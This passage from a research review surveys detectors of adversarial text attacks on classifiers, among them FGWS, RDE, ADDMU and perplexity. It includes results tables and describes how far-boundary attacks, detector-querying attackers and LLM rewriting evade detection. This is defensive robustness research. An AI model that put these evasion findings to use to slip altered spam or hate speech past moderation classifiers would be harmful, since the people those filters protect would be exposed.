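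Research on readers as detectors has the same gap. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked people to rate how suspicious altered sentences looked, but four attack programs made all the alterations. They also reprint some judgments of TextFooler's output collected by Morris and colleagues. Seven of ten judges thought a computer had altered the version of a review that contained the phrase "predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", while one in ten suspected the original. For another review, half of the judges suspected the original and half the altered version.

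### Text altered by language models

A large language model can also choose the replacement words. In an example from *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), a model changed "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting" to "you'll be advantaged with some fine acting". TextFooler's version was "you'll be recompense with some wondrous acting". The language model's sentence is grammatical, but it replaces a common word with a rare one, which is the pattern FGWS is designed to detect. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

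Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, measured detection directly, using spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news that language models had altered to mislead two classifiers, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The alterations affect the structure of the text as well as individual words, so detecting them is a broader problem than detecting word substitution.

Sultana and colleagues first tried to detect altered texts by their perplexity, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean texts. This method missed between 77% and 100% of the altered texts in 20 tests. Flagging 1% of texts at random would miss 99%. A version that measured perplexity in smaller windows of text missed at least 97% in every test. They explain that the altered texts read naturally, so their perplexity is close to that of clean text.

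Using a language model as the detector worked no better. It missed 92% to 100% of the altered texts, and in 19 of the 20 tests it flagged a larger share of the clean texts than of the altered ones. In one test on hate speech, it flagged 21% of the clean texts and 1% of the altered ones. The clean texts were probably the hateful originals, so the detector may have flagged them for their hateful content rather than for signs of alteration.

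The classifier's new labels may also have been correct for some of the altered texts. Sultana and colleagues inspected altered hate speech and toxic comments and found that they often seemed less aggressive than the originals, so some may no longer have been hateful or toxic.

A third test hints at how fragile the new labels are. The researchers had each altered text paraphrased before the classifier read it. This restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the spam, but for no more than 10% of the other texts. If the labels are that stable, detectors such as RS&V and WDR would have much less instability to detect than they do in text altered by attack programs. However, language models tend to soften hateful text when they paraphrase it, which would keep the label from changing back whether or not it was fragile.

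Perplexity has also failed in search ranking. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) compared original documents with versions that a language model had altered to mislead a ranking system, and found that their perplexities overlapped heavily. The paper suggests trying tools that recognise machine-written text, but leaves this to future work. Such tools would also flag text by honest writers who use a language model to polish their prose.

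None of these studies reports testing a detector built on substitution signatures. There also seems to be no published test of FGWS, WDR, RDE, RTD-Guard or GPS on text altered by a large language model, even in the 2026 papers. The closest evidence is these detectors' performance against BAE and BERT-Attack, which rely on BERT, a much older model.

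## Detection when attacks go beyond the decision boundary

Almost every result so far comes from attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, where the target model's confidence in its label is low. Yin and colleagues object that a detector can score well on these attacks by detecting the low confidence, without learning anything about the substitutions.

### From 57% to 95% with one more word

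One example is a post by a fan of the Steelers, an American football team, who boasts that they "still rock with six rings". The target model was about 100% confident in its original label. A standard attack changed "rock" to "trembles" and stopped there, leaving the model 57% confident in the wrong label. A far-boundary attack, which keeps substituting after the label changes, also changed "still" to "again", raising that confidence to 95%. A detector that flags every text on which the model is less than 90% confident would catch the first version and miss the second, although "trembles" is equally odd in both.

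Adversarial texts tend to lie close to the decision boundary, but the last word swap can carry a text well past it. In the film review that Mosca and colleagues used to illustrate WDR, the model ended up 98% confident in the wrong label.

To see whether detectors use the shortcut, Yin and colleagues looked at the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two labels. The texts that robust density estimation (RDE) caught had smaller gaps on average than those it missed. A cruder detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), gives better evidence. It uses only the model's confidence in its label and flags texts where that confidence is low. On standard attacks against BERT, MSP had a higher AUC than RDE in 11 of 16 tests.

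### The far-boundary test

The far-boundary attacks run until the model gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. The threshold is 0.7 for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs classified by how one sentence bears on the truth of the other. Yin and colleagues chose these values so that the model's average confidence would be about the same on attacked and clean texts.

An attacker loses little by continuing past the decision boundary. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%, and it needed 108 queries per text instead of 95. BAE's success rate fell more, from 58.9% to 52.2%. Crowdworkers who rated how well altered Yelp reviews preserved the original meaning gave standard attacks 4.11 out of 5 and far-boundary attacks 4.08, though one of the three attacks they rated only misspells words.

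The table averages results against BERT on SST-2, AG News, Yelp and SNLI for TextFooler and BAE, the two attacks in the study that replace whole words. DIST is a baseline that compares a text's distance from training texts of its predicted class with its distance from training texts of other classes. ADDMU is the detector that Yin and colleagues propose.

| Detector | Share caught, standard | Share caught, far-boundary | AUC, standard | AUC, far-boundary |
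|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 36.5% | 43.0% | 0.746 | 0.783 |
| FGWS | 56.2% | 56.1% | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| MSP | 67.6% | 48.2% | 0.870 | 0.810 |
| RDE | 65.6% | 46.0% | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| DIST | 64.2% | 43.9% | 0.852 | 0.803 |
| ADDMU | 72.1% | 66.5% | 0.899 | 0.885 |

(The share caught is at a 10% false positive rate.)

MSP, RDE and DIST each lose about 20 percentage points on average, and FGWS, which trailed all three on standard attacks, overtakes them. Some individual drops are much larger. The share of TextFooler attacks on Yelp that RDE detects falls from 72.0% to 31.5%, though these figures need some caution because RDE caught 97.9% of standard TextFooler attacks on Yelp in the original tests by Yoo and colleagues. FGWS holds steady on average, but its share falls from 37.6% to 20.4% against BAE on SST-2.

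Every AUC in Yin and colleagues' study is above 0.5, which means existing detectors separate far-boundary attacks from clean texts better than chance. Yin and colleagues write that these detectors do worse than random guessing because they treat an F1 of 50 as chance, and RDE and DIST fall below that in several tests. But with equal classes and a 10% false positive rate, a detector that flags texts at random catches 10% of attacks and has an F1 of 16.7. RDE's F1 of 45.0 against far-boundary TextFooler attacks on SST-2 means it caught 31.9% of them, about three times the chance rate.

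Among the far-boundary tests, MSP's 10.2% against Pruthi's misspellings on SNLI is the result closest to chance. One score in the paper is below chance, but it comes from a standard attack. RDE had an F1 of 15.6 against ordinary TextFooler texts when the target was a BiLSTM.

The far-boundary test also leaves part of the shortcut in place. MSP uses only confidence, so its AUC would be 0.5 if attacked and clean texts had the same distribution of confidence, but it is 0.81. BERT is probably close to certain about most clean texts, so an attacked text at 92% still stands out even if the averages match. An attack that pushed texts further past the boundary could reduce RDE's performance more than this test did.

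### Two kinds of uncertainty

ADDMU looks for doubt that the model's confidence no longer reveals. It measures data uncertainty by making 100 copies of a text, masking between 10% and 40% of the words in each at random, and averaging the model's doubt about its original label y:

DU(x) = (1/100) Σ (1 − p_y(xᵢ))

For model uncertainty it leaves the text alone and disturbs the model. It runs the model ten times with dropout, which disables random units of the network and which developers normally use only in training. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of class i in run j, and p̄ᵢ is the average over the runs, then

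MU(x) = average over classes i of (1/10) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)²

The two numbers have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean texts with at least as much uncertainty. It then combines the p-values by Fisher's method. If q is their product, the combined value is

q (1 − ln q)

If a text has p-values of 0.05 and 0.04, q is 0.002 and the combined value is 0.014, so a 10% cut-off flags the text. If the p-values are 0.05 and 0.50, the combined value is 0.117 and the text is not flagged. The formula assumes that the two uncertainties are independent in clean text, which is unlikely, but the ranking of texts doesn't depend on that assumption.

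Yin and colleagues report that ADDMU raises AUC over earlier detectors by 3.6 percentage points on standard attacks and 6.0 on far-boundary ones. They also report that it keeps more than 90% of its performance on far-boundary attacks, which is true of AUC but not of the share of attacks it catches. That share fell from 48.2% to 34.9% against BAE on SNLI. With RoBERTa as the target model, it fell from 78.4% to 54.6% against TextFooler on SST-2, slightly below MSP's 55.3%.

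Masking accounts for much of the detector's success on ordinary text. Data uncertainty alone caught 97.2% of far-boundary TextFooler attacks on AG News, compared with 97.5% for the full detector. Averaging RDE's score over masked copies also raised the share of far-boundary TextFooler attacks it caught on Yelp from 31.5% to 61.5%. Attacked texts therefore seem to remain sensitive to missing words even after the model has become confident about them. Masking works less well on SNLI, probably because it removes too much from sentences of about eight words. Data uncertainty caught only 31.6% of attacks there, and combining it with model uncertainty caught 53.6%, fewer than the 60.2% caught by model uncertainty alone.

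Some of ADDMU's misses are hard to count as errors because the attack changed the review's sentiment. Yin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to relabel attacked reviews. Among BAE's attacks on SST-2, the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the texts ADDMU missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed text, the attack had replaced "a bright sheen" with "a bad sheen".

ADDMU must run the target model at least 110 times per text, which its paper says takes "a bit more time". The defender must also be able to switch on the model's dropout, which rules out most rented classifiers. ADDMU's developers tuned its settings on 100 attacked texts per dataset, although the paper calls the method unsupervised.

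### The stronger attacks of Yoo and colleagues

Yoo and colleagues had already run a similar test on IMDb. They assumed an attacker who knows that RDE relies on the model's internal representation but can't read the model's parameters. These attacks also continue until the model is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. The table gives AUC for the original and modified attacks.

| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
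|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.769 → 0.790 | 0.784 → 0.844 | 0.717 → 0.737 | 0.761 → 0.817 |
| FGWS | 0.871 → 0.879 | 0.880 → 0.905 | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.936 → 0.953 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.945 → 0.930 | 0.940 → 0.904 | 0.924 → 0.907 | 0.933 → 0.901 |
| RDE | 0.977 → 0.947 | 0.986 → 0.929 | 0.952 → 0.924 | 0.972 → 0.920 |

(For TextFooler on RoBERTa, the paper prints RDE's loss as 5.0 points, but its own AUCs differ by 5.7.)

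Yin and colleagues say the problem is more severe than this earlier test suggested, but most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. RDE's AUC fell by an average of 4.2 points in the earlier test and by 4.2 points in their word-replacement tests. In the latter, though, the share of adversarial texts caught at a 10% false positive rate fell by almost 20 points.

As a defence, Yoo and colleagues briefly retrained the classifier on 80 standard attacked texts that the defender had already caught, to make it as unsure as possible about them. This version, RDE+, had AUCs between 0.942 and 0.956 against the stronger attacks, recovering about 30% to 65% of the lost AUC. RoBERTa's accuracy on its normal task barely changed. But RDE+, unlike RDE, needs attacked texts.

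The stronger attacks change more words, which is probably why perplexity and FGWS detect them better. They also raised the average number of queries from 625 to 786 for TextFooler against RoBERTa. Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade RDE. When they approximated such an attacker, the resulting text had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity, and differed more from the original. They argue that people, or detectors that don't use the model's internals, could then catch it.

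### Attackers who can query the detector

An attacker who knows about FGWS needs a different response, one that has little to do with distance from the decision boundary. Mozes and colleagues' preliminary test with equally frequent words did not settle how well FGWS would hold up. Wang and colleagues' test on AG News, in which attacks could query the detector, comes closer to an answer. The table gives its results averaged over all five attacks, as classification accuracies after correction, not detection rates.

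| Defence | Attacker queries the CNN alone | Attacker queries CNN and detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| FGWS | 77.1% | 47.6% |
| RS&V | 86.0% | 84.8% |

FGWS loses almost three quarters of its benefit when attackers can see its verdicts, while RS&V loses about one point. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks get around FGWS by using common words. FGWS is still robust to attackers who go past the decision boundary without seeing its verdicts. The test covers only one dataset and one small network.

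Detectors can fail in the other direction too: Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, found that attackers can make them raise false alarms.

### Which detectors depend on closeness

Perplexity depends only on the text, so the attacked model's confidence can't affect it. Most other detectors measure how that model reacts when the text is changed, so the effect of an attack going further past the decision boundary depends on how much of the attack the detector undoes.

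WDR hides one word at a time and records the logit margin that remains. With two labels, a confidence of 57% is a margin of about 0.3, and 95% is a margin of about 2.9. If hiding an inserted word lowers the margin by 2, a text at 57% falls to -1.7 and its label flips, while a text at 95% falls to 0.9 and keeps its label. Attacks that push texts further past the decision boundary would therefore produce fewer of the negative scores that WDR's classifier relies on.

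FGWS and RTD-Guard change several words at once and measure how much the classifier's confidence shifts. If the change undoes the attack and confidence in the wrong label drops to 4%, the shift is 0.53 from a starting confidence of 57% and 0.91 from 95%. In that case, attacks that go further past the boundary are easier to detect. If too many of the attacker's words remain, the classifier keeps the wrong label and the detector misses the text. Zhu and colleagues justify RTD-Guard partly by claiming that attacks often leave texts just past the boundary, but the collection they tested it on contains only standard attacks.

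UAPAD, a detector by Gao, Dou and colleagues, relies on adversarial texts being close to the decision boundary. It adds the same small shift to the word vectors of every text and flags the texts whose predicted label changes. Its accuracy on AG News was between 94.4% and 95.8% for three standard attacks. It should miss more attacks that produce a wrong label with high confidence, because the shift is less likely to change that label. The sharpness-based detector, which searches for a damaging shift for each text separately, probably has a similar weakness.

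Tuck and Verma also start from the premise that adversarial texts lie close to the decision boundary, but their method, GPS, measures how much the embedding moves rather than whether the label changes. ADDMU's results with masked copies give some reason to expect that this signal will persist when attacks go beyond the boundary.

| Detector | Tested past the boundary? | Measured result, or expectation |
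|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | yes, in two studies | measured: usually improves |
| FGWS | yes, in two studies | measured: mostly steady, with one large drop against BAE |
| MSP, DIST | yes | measured: large drop in most tests |
| RDE | yes, in two studies | measured: large drop in share caught |
| ADDMU | yes | measured: smaller drop |
| VoteTRANS | yes, on 19 attacked texts | measured: F1 of 79.2 |
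| RS&V | only against attackers who query it | inferred: moderate risk |
| WDR | no | inferred: likely drop |
| RTD-Guard | no | inferred: could rise or fall |
| GPS | no | inferred: some drop |
| Sharpness, UAPAD | no | inferred: likely drop |
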